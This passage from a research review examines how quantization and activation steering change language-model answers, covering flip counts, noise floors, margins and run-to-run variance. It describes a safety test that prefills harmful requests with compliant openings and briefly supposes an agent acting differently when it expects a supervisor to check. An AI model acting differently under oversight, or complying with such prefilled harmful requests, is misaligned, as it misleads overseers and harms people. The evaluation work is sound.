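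An agent can pursue a fixed goal and still behave inconsistently, or fail consistently without pursuing a goal. For example, an agent that was trying to avoid paying refunds might deny one request but approve an identical one because it expected a supervisor to check. An agent that misread dates in one particular format would fail the same way every time, without any goal behind the error. The post accepts the objection but argues that the narrower finding still matters, because an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong records does damage whatever the reason.

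Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion because they believe the tasks they tested had well-specified objectives, which gave a model little opportunity to learn the wrong goal from its training. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers specified the objective badly, because greater capability would reduce the scatter without correcting the goal.

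## Experiments on compression and activation steering

In the conversation studies, the text a model read could differ between runs as well as between formats. Experiments that alter the model itself avoid this problem because the wording of each item stays the same. Researchers have closely studied two such interventions: compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs, and activation steering, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction. Nearly all of these experiments took one answer per item in each condition, so they show which answers changed but not how much a model's answers vary when the same item is repeated.

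### Quantization and the origin of flips

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. Quantization uses fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a common method divides the weights into small groups and spaces the 16 values evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. The 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space and produces slightly different raw scores for the tokens.

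Developers usually justify a compressed model by showing that its average score has barely moved. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that many individual answers can change even so. They compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed copies and counted flips, meaning items whose answer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Accuracy stayed within 1% for most combinations of model, method and task. But a 4-bit method from the bitsandbytes library flipped 8–16% of the answers on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions flipped 12–30%. When the researchers deleted some of a model's last layers or removed individual weights, flips also rose steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

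Gains and losses balance even though a changed answer to a four-option question has more ways of being wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. The margin tends to be smaller on questions the model gets wrong, so small errors in the weights change those answers more often. Quantizing the largest Llama 2 model to 4 bits with bitsandbytes changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU and 5.0% of its right ones.

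That difference isn't enough on its own. If the model had been right on 60% of the questions, an exact balance would require 57% of the changed wrong answers to become right, well above the one in three expected by chance. This could happen if the model often split most of its probability between the right option and one wrong one.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same weakness as accuracy. It depends on the average log-probability of the tokens, so higher probabilities on some tokens can offset lower ones on others.

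### One answer per condition

Flips are counted by comparing one answer from the original model with one from the compressed copy. On multiple-choice tests, each answer is the option with the highest probability, so there is no sampling. The table shows two hypothetical compressed copies of a model on four questions, under the assumption that the greedy answer is the more likely result.

| | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
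|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the four questions | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Greedy score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Greedy answers that flipped | – | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mean over samples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Within-item variance, W | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Counting flips detects the reshuffling in Copy A and misses the spreading in Copy B.

Reward models are an example of flips without any spread. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. It doesn't sample, so apart from small numerical differences it gives the same answer the same score every time. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested reward models on 2,985 pairs of answers, where the model should score the better answer higher. A 4-bit copy of one small model was right on 88.38% of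 pairs, against 88.41% for the original. Yet 119 of its decisions had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. W was essentially zero before and after, so all 119 flips were reshuffling.

Shewale and colleagues stress that changed decisions aren't necessarily harmful. When they used six compressed reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the compressed models' pick differed from the original model's on 15–66% of problems. The final answer changed on only 3–10%, because many of the solutions reached the same answer.

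Flips are still useful for judging compression, where the aim is usually a copy that behaves like the original. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to guide the design of a 4-bit method for part of the model's computation. On Qwen3-8B, the paper's changes halved the share of MMLU answers that differed from the original's, from 16.3% to 8.2%. The average accuracy loss across its tests fell by only 0.4 percentage points, so accuracy alone would have made the improvement look small.

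### Flips without compression

A flip count also needs a noise floor, because answers can change even if nobody compresses the model. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, point out that researchers often run the original and the copy on different software, and always on separate server instances. They measured these effects on two models that choose one option from a fixed list, using the same 2,400 decisions each time:

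| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Server restarted with identical settings | 0–0.92% |
| Different software for running the model | 0.25–0.67% |
| Batch size | 0.33–0.62% |
| Different code for one type of layer | 0.42–0.58% |
| 8-bit copy | 0.88–2.12% |
| 4-bit copy | 3.50–5.79% |

The 4-bit copies clearly changed more decisions than any other source. The effect of the 8-bit copies was sometimes hard to distinguish from that of a restart. For example, one 8-bit copy changed 21 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit copy of the same model changed 20.

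On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the bigger model got six fewer right than the original. 436 answers changed from right to wrong, and about 430 changed from wrong to right. Blagojevich and Sunderland count about 1,000 changes in all because they include switches from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues leave out.

The noise floor varies too much between set-ups to be carried over from one study to another. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found no changes in 2,294 decisions when they reran a small decision model with different batch sizes or a different item order. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that rerunning the same models greedily on reworded GSM8K problems changed 1.2–2.3% of outcomes, about equally in both directions.

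For very small models, even light compression can change many answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5% against 49.6% for the original, but 5.0% of its answers differed from the original's. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8%, and 15.8% of its answers differed from those of the 8-bit copy.

### Decision margins and temperature

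Most flips happen where the original model was nearly undecided. Shewale and colleagues describe this with a formula for the chance that a decision flips:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the original model's margin (the difference between its scores for the two answers), σ is the standard deviation of the changes quantization makes to the margins, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A decision with a margin of one σ should flip about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two σ about 2% of the time. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method tested, at least 89% of flips had a margin below two σ. The formula predicted too many flips in every one of these combinations, but too few for some language models acting as judges.

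In Khan and Tiwari's experiment, the original margin was also a good predictor of which decisions would change under 4-bit compression. If someone picked one changed and one unchanged decision at random, the changed one would have the smaller margin about 91% of the time.

This makes flips an especially poor sign of lost consistency, since a near-tie can flip with almost no change in the sampled answers.

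Knowing how compression generally changes margins would help predict its effect on sampled answers. Random shifts in either direction would mostly raise some success rates and lower others. If compression systematically shrank the margins, it would act like a higher temperature, which also shrinks the gaps between raw scores. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the right one leads by 2 units on one question and trails by 2 on another. At temperature 1, the success rates are 0.88 and 0.12. Shrinking both gaps by 10% changes the rates to 0.86 and 0.14, as would raising the temperature to 1.11. The mean stays at 0.5 and no greedy answer changes, but W rises from 0.105 to 0.122.

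The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), who found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size, and that this predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of about one percentage point. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a margin, so flips must also involve some other shift. Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage in reward models too, but allowing for it didn't improve their predictions of which decisions would flip. In Khan and Tiwari's model, the margins shifted by a roughly constant amount and didn't shrink.

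Khan and Tiwari also found large changes in probability with hardly any flips. When they deleted six layers from their model, only 0.9% of its decisions changed on items like those in its training data, but the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Adjusting one temperature setting reduced the gap to 3.6%, so much of the damage resembled a change of temperature. Sampling from those probabilities could have shown a large change in W without a matching change in the flip count.

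### Sampling a compressed model repeatedly

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tests whether small chat models still refuse harmful requests after compression, and samples the compressed models more than once per item. In the main experiment, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, so the model had to continue or back out. A language-model judge then decided whether the reply provided the requested content.

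Most of the experiment used greedy decoding, and the original models reproduced their own replies exactly. Their 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the original on 3–10% of requests, but the overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly. Kaya therefore doesn't count a changed verdict on a single request as evidence that quantization had an effect.

Kaya also sampled three replies per request from the original and the 4-bit copy, calculated the variance of the verdicts on each request, and averaged it over all 562 requests. This average is W, with verdicts of "harmful" and "not harmful" instead of right and wrong. The table compares it with the change in the rate of harmful replies under greedy decoding.

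| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| W, original | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| W, 4-bit copy | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| Change in W, with 95% interval | +0.028 (0.013 to 0.043) | +0.009 (−0.005 to 0.024) |
| Change in harmful replies, in points | +6.2 | 0.0 |

Verdicts on Qwen's replies clearly became more variable, but the rate of harmful replies also rose by 6.2 points. If no request had become less likely to get a harmful reply, that rise could have increased W by as much as 0.062. W rose by 0.028, well below that limit, so the higher rate alone could explain the increase.

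For Llama, the 90% interval for the change in the rate was −3.0 to +3.0 points, within Kaya's equivalence margin of 5 points, but the interval for the change in W included zero. Each model therefore meets only half of the definition of induced unreliability.

The judge may have caused some of the variation. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen replies reached that limit. The judge disagreed with human labels on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off and 12.9% of those that ended earlier. If the harmful part began at different points in the sampled replies, the cut-off could have led to different verdicts even when all of the replies would have complied if allowed to continue.

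As a type of sham control, Kaya also shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. This moved the rate of harmful replies up or down by several points, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The increase in Qwen's harmful replies therefore came from the particular rounding errors in that copy, and a different 4-bit method might not cause it. A copy that Kaya made with llama.cpp, another popular program, showed no such shift. The same caution about generalizing should apply to any change in W.

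### Steering and variation across items

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. At a chosen layer, the activity at each token is a long list of numbers, h. Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h_new = h + αv

One common way to find the steering vector v is to average the model's activity over examples that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract its average activity over examples that don't. Adding v should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely.

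Researchers often call steering vectors unreliable, usually meaning that the effect differs between items. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering often worked on average, but on some questions it had no effect or the opposite effect. Braun calls this variation across "samples", where each sample is a different question.

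Steering worked more reliably when the training examples pointed in similar directions and when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. These findings help predict which behaviours are hard to steer, but they don't show whether a steered model answers the same question differently each time.

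The two types of variation can move in opposite directions. Suppose steering raises the success rate on one question from 0.6 to 1 and lowers it on another from 0.4 to 0. The mean stays at 0.5, and the effect differs greatly between the questions. But the model now gives a consistent result on each question, so W falls from 0.24 to zero.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure of stability labelled "Var" but defines it in two different ways. A summary table describes it as the variance, across inputs, of the change in the probability of the target answer. The formula in the appendix gives the variance of correctness across inputs.

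The published values fit only the definition based on changes. "Var" is always 0.00 for unsteered models, as it must be if it measures change from the unsteered model. The appendix formula would give 0.24 for a model with 58% accuracy. Neither definition uses repeated answers to the same question, so the "Var" column doesn't measure W.

Some of the results could easily be mistaken for induced unreliability. On questions about refusal, one steering method lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 66% to 62%, with a "Var" of 0.25. This means the change in the target probability had a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, on a scale where the largest possible change is 1. Steering clearly caused large changes on many questions, in different directions. It is impossible to tell from the published figures whether this was spreading or reshuffling.

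### Steering that made answers steadier

Strong steering can also reduce variation between runs. Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, used Llama-3.1-8B to check whether space mission designs met written requirements. The model output "yes" too often, so they steered it to make that answer less likely by changing the output of one to three attention heads, small components that combine information from different tokens. They ran each combination of steering strength and temperature 20 times on a development set of about 30 requirements.

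They measured precision, the share of the model's yes answers that were correct, and recall, the share of met requirements that the model recognised. Above a certain strength, neither figure varied between runs for two of the three versions, even at higher temperatures. These figures describe the whole set, so two requirements could have swapped results without changing either figure, but this is unlikely to have happened throughout 20 runs.

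The model's outputs became more consistent mainly because more of them were "no". Recall fell as the steering strength increased, and outputs that are always "no" have zero variance.

The consistency didn't carry over to 40 new requirements, half of which the designs met. Darm and colleagues used the lowest steering strengths that had eliminated the variation on the development set. The results below are for the version that steered a single attention head. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published precision and recall.

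| | Precision | Recall | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, one answer | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | about 60% |
| Unsteered, majority of six | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.00 | about 62% |
| Steered, one answer | 0.93 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | about 62% |
| Steered, majority of six | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | about 54% |

With one answer per requirement, steering left accuracy almost unchanged but made precision and recall more variable. Majority voting cut the steered model's recall from 0.25 to 0.07 but hardly affected the unsteered model's recall. The drop is further evidence of inconsistency, because most of the steered model's correct yes answers must have come from requirements where it usually said no.

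The intervention may therefore have made the model less consistent at about the same accuracy, even though its designers chose it for stability. The evidence is weak because the test was small and Darm and colleagues didn't report the variance for each requirement. The steered model also gave only about five yes answers per run, so one wrong yes could noticeably lower its precision.

### Shrinking a variance while holding a mean fixed

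Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, designed an intervention that reduces the variance and preserves the mean of a quantity describing the choice of the next token, so it only superficially resembles induced unreliability in reverse. For each candidate token x, this quantity, δ(x), is the difference between the logarithms of the probability p(x) that the model gives x and the probability that a stronger model gives it. The mean of δ, μ, shows how far the two models differ overall, and its variance shows how unevenly they differ across tokens.

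When the disagreement is large enough, the method replaces the model's probabilities with new ones proportional to

p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The term with λ makes a token less likely the further its disagreement lies from the mean. The method then sets ν to keep the mean disagreement, μ, unchanged. Under the new probabilities, the disagreement has a smaller variance.

Chakrabarti tested this intervention on six models that wrote long factual answers. The intervention reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, so the average quality of the answers improved substantially. The preserved mean is therefore not the mean score. The smaller variance also doesn't imply that repeated answers to one question became more alike. A measure of how much the generated texts overlapped changed by only about 1% on average.

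Chakrabarti attributes the improvement to the smaller variance, since the mean disagreement didn't change. However, the method uses the stronger model at every step, which provides information the smaller model lacks about which tokens to avoid. Part of the improvement may come from that information.

### Data that could settle the question

None of these compression and steering experiments showed both an unchanged mean and a rise in W. Kaya came closest, but measured the mean on greedy replies and W on sampled replies.

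A larger version of Kaya's experiment could give a clearer answer. The interval for Llama's change in W implies a standard error of about 0.007. If the true rise is 0.009, the experiment would need roughly 3,000 requests, with three samples each, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, an ordinary change in the rate could explain a rise that small unless the margin for the mean were less than one point, and a margin that narrow would require far more data.

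Multiple-choice experiments allow a test that takes much less compute. Khan and T saved the model's scores for every option on all 8,398 questions, so anyone with the data could calculate the mean and W for the original and each compressed copy without generating new answers. The same approach would work for the steering benchmark, which already uses the probability of the target answer on each question. The test would cover only short answers without written reasoning, but it could show whether any of these interventions makes a model less consistent while its average stays the same.
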